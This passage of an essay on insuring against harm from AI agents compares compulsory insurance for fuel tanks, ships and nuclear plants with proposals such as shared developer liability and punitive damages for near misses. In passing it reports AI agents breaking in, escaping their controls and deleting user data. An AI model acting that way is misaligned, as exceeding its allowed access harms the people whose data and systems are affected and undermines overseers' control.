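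The study compares insurance priced by risk with a public fund that charged everyone the same, so it does not show what would have happened with no requirement. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue more broadly for compulsory insurance. Small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt, and they ignore safety rules when the regulator has too few inspectors to visit them all. Checking a firm's insurance certificate takes much less work than inspecting its tanks.

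For AI agents, that argument depends on what the insurer can observe. A tank's age and material are easy to record and change slowly. An insurer could also check fairly easily whether an agent delays large deletions so that a person can review them. Judging how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations would be much harder, and an update could make a recent inspection useless.

A certificate does not guarantee payment, either. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2011) examined 25 tank policies from 12 insurers. All had the required amount of cover, but three insurers stopped covering a tank once its owner took it out of service, even though the law still required the owner to have cover. All 25 policies covered only claims made during the policy period or shortly afterwards. A subsidiary that dissolved a month after an erasure might leave the households with no policy to claim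 on, unless the law required cover to continue for several years. The tank rule that an insurer must pay even if its customer is bankrupt would be worth copying.

### Certificates for ships

American law on oil spills goes further and limits an insurer's reasons for refusing to pay. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a ship's owner and operator are jointly and severally liable for a spill, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. The owners or operators of most ships over 300 gross tons, and of tankers over 100, must prove in advance that they can pay up to that limit, according to the Federal Register's *Financial Responsibility-Vessels; Superseded Pollution Funds* (2021). The Coast Guard then issues a certificate of financial responsibility.

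A ship without a certificate of financial responsibility may not be able to enter an American port. The U.S. Coast Guard's *About Vessel Certification* lists other penalties, including detention, seizure of the ship and fines of up to $44,539 a day. The rule works even against a foreign company that owns only one ship, because the company needs access to American ports, which the government controls.

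Victims can also claim directly against whoever guaranteed the ship. The guarantor can use the shipowner's own defences, or show that the spill resulted from wilful misconduct, but according to the text of the act on FindLaw, it cannot use other defences it might have had against the shipowner. For example, it could not refuse to pay a fishing village because the shipowner had lied on an application form.

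Established insurers disliked this. West P&I, a mutual insurer, told its shipowner members in *OPA 90* (1994) that it would not become a guarantor because it did not want claimants to be able to sue it directly. The certificate rules were due to take effect in the month of publication, and independent schemes were set up to supply the guarantees. Gard's *US Pollution Certificates of Financial Responsibility (COFRs)* (1996) describes a Bermuda company with $25 million of capital that other insurers' managers had helped to create solely to provide them.

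A risk may be insurable even if existing insurers refuse to cover it. But a company set up only to issue guarantees could be unable to pay the damages it owed if several ships had accidents at once, so a regulator has to check its finances too.

A similar certificate for AI agents would need an equivalent of the port. Online marketplaces could refuse to list an agent without a certificate, and cloud companies could refuse to host it. That would cover the subsidiary in the running example, but it would not stop someone from running an uncertified agent on a home computer.

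### The nuclear pool

No single insurer would cover the worst accident at a nuclear plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with this in layers. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the amounts as of July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, for a premium averaging $1.1 million a year at a site with one reactor | $500 million per site |
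| Second | Every reactor owner, after the accident | Up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge | Every reactor owner, if a court expects claims to exceed the first two layers | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million |
| Beyond that | Nobody automatically; Congress must consider further relief | Not fixed |

The owners do not have to pay the second layer in advance, so $15 billion is available without sitting idle. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million, well within the first layer.

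The act also caps what the industry must pay at a little over $16 billion, because Congress wanted to encourage private companies to build reactors. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster has passed ¥10 trillion, several times the cap. Such a cap leaves part of the judgment-proof problem unsolved. It also helps the largest companies most, since they have the most assets to lose to an unlimited claim.

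The pool charges the same maximum for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one. This gives owners little direct reward for care, but it gives each of them a reason to worry about how safely the others run their reactors. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up their own body to inspect one another's plants. The pool was probably not the main reason, since the accident had threatened the industry's future as well as its finances.

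### Making AI developers pay for each other

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes something similar for the largest AI developers. If one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. A formula would set each developer's share according to how risky it was, using measures such as computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

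In an earlier example, a developer worth $100 billion had agents that could do $2 trillion of damage. Alone, the developer would take a precaution only if it reduced expected harm by at least twenty times its cost. If five such developers shared the liability, they could lose $500 billion between them, a quarter of the damage, so they would gain from any precaution that reduced expected harm by more than four times its cost. Each would also have a reason to find out what the others were doing. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on standards and perhaps insure one another, as large American law firms do.

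One objection is that a developer might take more risks if its rivals would pay. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay nothing until the responsible company has used up its own money. A careless developer would then have as much to lose as it does now, but no more. Friedman also sees a case for the others intervening earlier, since the failing company might be best able to repair the damage. They could then lend it the money instead of giving it.

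The formula is a bigger weakness, because computing power and revenue measure a developer's size, not how careful it is. If the formula ignored precautions, taking them would not reduce a developer's share. Inspecting rivals would help only if those rivals revealed how their systems worked. Companies that agree on safety standards can also use them to keep newcomers out. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from competition law, which would make such agreements easier whether they were meant to improve safety or to exclude newcomers.

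The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law, since it applies only after a court has found a developer liable for more than it can pay. The 40,000 households would get nothing from it because their loss is too small and the company responsible is a subsidiary whose parent has plenty of money.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for catastrophes before they happen, because courts cannot collect $2 trillion after a disaster and might not exist after the worst ones. A flaw that could cause a catastrophe may first cause smaller accidents. In a 2024 paper, Weil argued that when a small accident shows that a developer was running a much larger risk, courts should award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss.

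Suppose a flaw in a developer's AI agent has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm, and the developer can pay only $100 billion. On average, $190 million of harm a year would go unpaid. If the same flaw also has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident, a court could add $1.9 billion to the damages for that accident. The developer would then expect to pay an extra $190 million a year, which matches the average unpaid harm from the catastrophe. A precaution that halved both risks would reduce that extra payment by an average of $95 million a year.

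A small developer could not pay $1.9 billion, so Weil would also require insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. An insurer facing bills of that size would have good reason to inspect the developer before insuring it. The insurer would not have to cover the catastrophe itself, which no insurer could pay for.

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 are roughly the kind of event Weil has in mind, because the damage was limited but the same behaviour could have done much more harm in another setting. Damages in such a case would be hard to calculate, because a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If experts' estimates differed by a factor of 100, the damages based on them would too.

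American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that these damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's loss. In the example they are 190 times the loss. Some states forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, so a legislature would have to change several rules at once. The approach would also give developers a strong reason to hide small accidents or settle them quietly, and it does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident first.

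Weil's proposal is still useful for deciding how seriously to treat a small accident. A regulator could take the same approach without punitive damages, by requiring more insurance from a developer whose agents have already escaped their controls.

### The insurance market in 2026

Both compulsory insurance and Weil's scheme need insurers willing to sell cover for AI, and some are withdrawing. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. This would probably include harm caused by an agent built on a language model. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader clause that excludes claims involving any use of AI from policies covering company directors and professional mistakes.

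The new clauses probably change little for the subsidiary in the running example. Standard American general policies already exclude electronic data from their definition of tangible property, so they probably would not have covered the erased files. The subsidiary would need a separate policy for technology companies, and would have to check that policy for AI exclusions too.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. An insurer can spread one customer's $400 million loss over thousands of other customers, but not if all of them use the same model and claim on the same day. The erasure of 40,000 households' files is a small example of this problem.

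Specialist companies have started to insure losses that general policies exclude. In 2025, Armilla, which arranges cover through Lloyd's of London, began offering policies for losses from underperforming AI. The insurer tests the system first and pays if its performance later falls below the expected level. A mistake within the expected error rate might not be covered, so the policy might not pay for a disaster caused by an agent already known to have a 2% chance of one each year. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, ties insurance for agents to an audit against its own safety standard. This is similar to the running example, where the premium depends on how careful the company is.

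Advertised limits for such policies have been in the tens of millions of dollars, enough to cover the households' losses but not a catastrophe. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base prices. If a law required $20 million of cover now, some careful companies would probably be unable to buy it at a reasonable price, which would amount to a ban for them.

### Whether more insured liability helps victims

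Even where liability insurance is available, it may cost the people it protects more than it is worth. Many scholars favour strict liability for AI because victims will struggle to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that they overlook who pays for the insurance. Companies recover its cost through their prices, so the many customers who already have health insurance or other policies pay twice to cover the same injury. Strict liability would greatly increase this duplication. If the extra cost exceeded the benefit of having fewer accidents, customers would be worse off even though they were safer.

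In the running example, the precaution brings a net gain of only $50,000 a year, so the margin is narrow. Suppose running the insurance and handling claims costs 40 cents for every dollar paid out, or $80,000 a year. If the price of the agent rose to cover the precaution, the payouts and this overhead, the households would together pay $30,000 a year more than they would lose on average with no liability and no precaution, or 75 cents each. Some would pay that to avoid a possible $500 loss, but others would not.

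The result depends on the cost of the precaution. If it cost $50,000 instead of $150,000, the gain would be $150,000, which would easily cover the cost of the insurance. Few households insure their files, so there may also be little duplicate coverage. Where people do have their own insurance, their insurer can often recover its payment from the company at fault, which reduces the double cost but adds legal expenses.

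Geistfeld's argument is also about people who pay for liability through prices. The drivers whose car bookings disappeared in the PocketOS deletion were not paying Cursor or Anthropic for anything. Strangers like them do not pay for a company's insurance, and liability makes the company take account of harm to them that it could otherwise ignore. The argument is therefore strongest for modest injuries to customers who already have insurance, and much weaker for large losses to people who never chose the product.

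### Small firms

In the Texas study, mostly small firms closed, and larger ones gained. Boomhower concluded that part of the lost production may have done society more harm than good. But an AI market with fewer companies would give customers less choice of contract terms, which already differ little among the main suppliers.

Requiring insurance can favour large firms because of fixed costs, even if premiums don't. In the running example, full cover with the precaution in place costs $5 per household, whether a company serves 40,000 households or 400. But if an insurer required a $20,000 audit each year, it would add 50 cents per household for the larger company and $50 for the smaller one, on a product that costs $100.

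Large companies may not have to buy insurance. The federal tank rules let big fuel sellers rely on their own finances if they pass a strict test. This is sensible for a company that can pay, but it saves that company the insurer's margin, and no insurer inspects its precautions.

A legislature could reduce the burden by requiring less cover for agents that can do less damage, such as those that can read files but not delete them. A marketplace could arrange one policy for hundreds of small developers and share the cost of audits, although that would give the marketplace more power over them.

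Exempting small companies altogether would be simpler, but the exemption would have to count everyone who uses the same agent, whichever company sold it to them. Otherwise the parent could do what the Ackermans did with their taxis. If companies with fewer than 5,000 customers needed no cover, it could divide its 40,000 households among twenty subsidiaries with 2,000 each, and none of them would need any.
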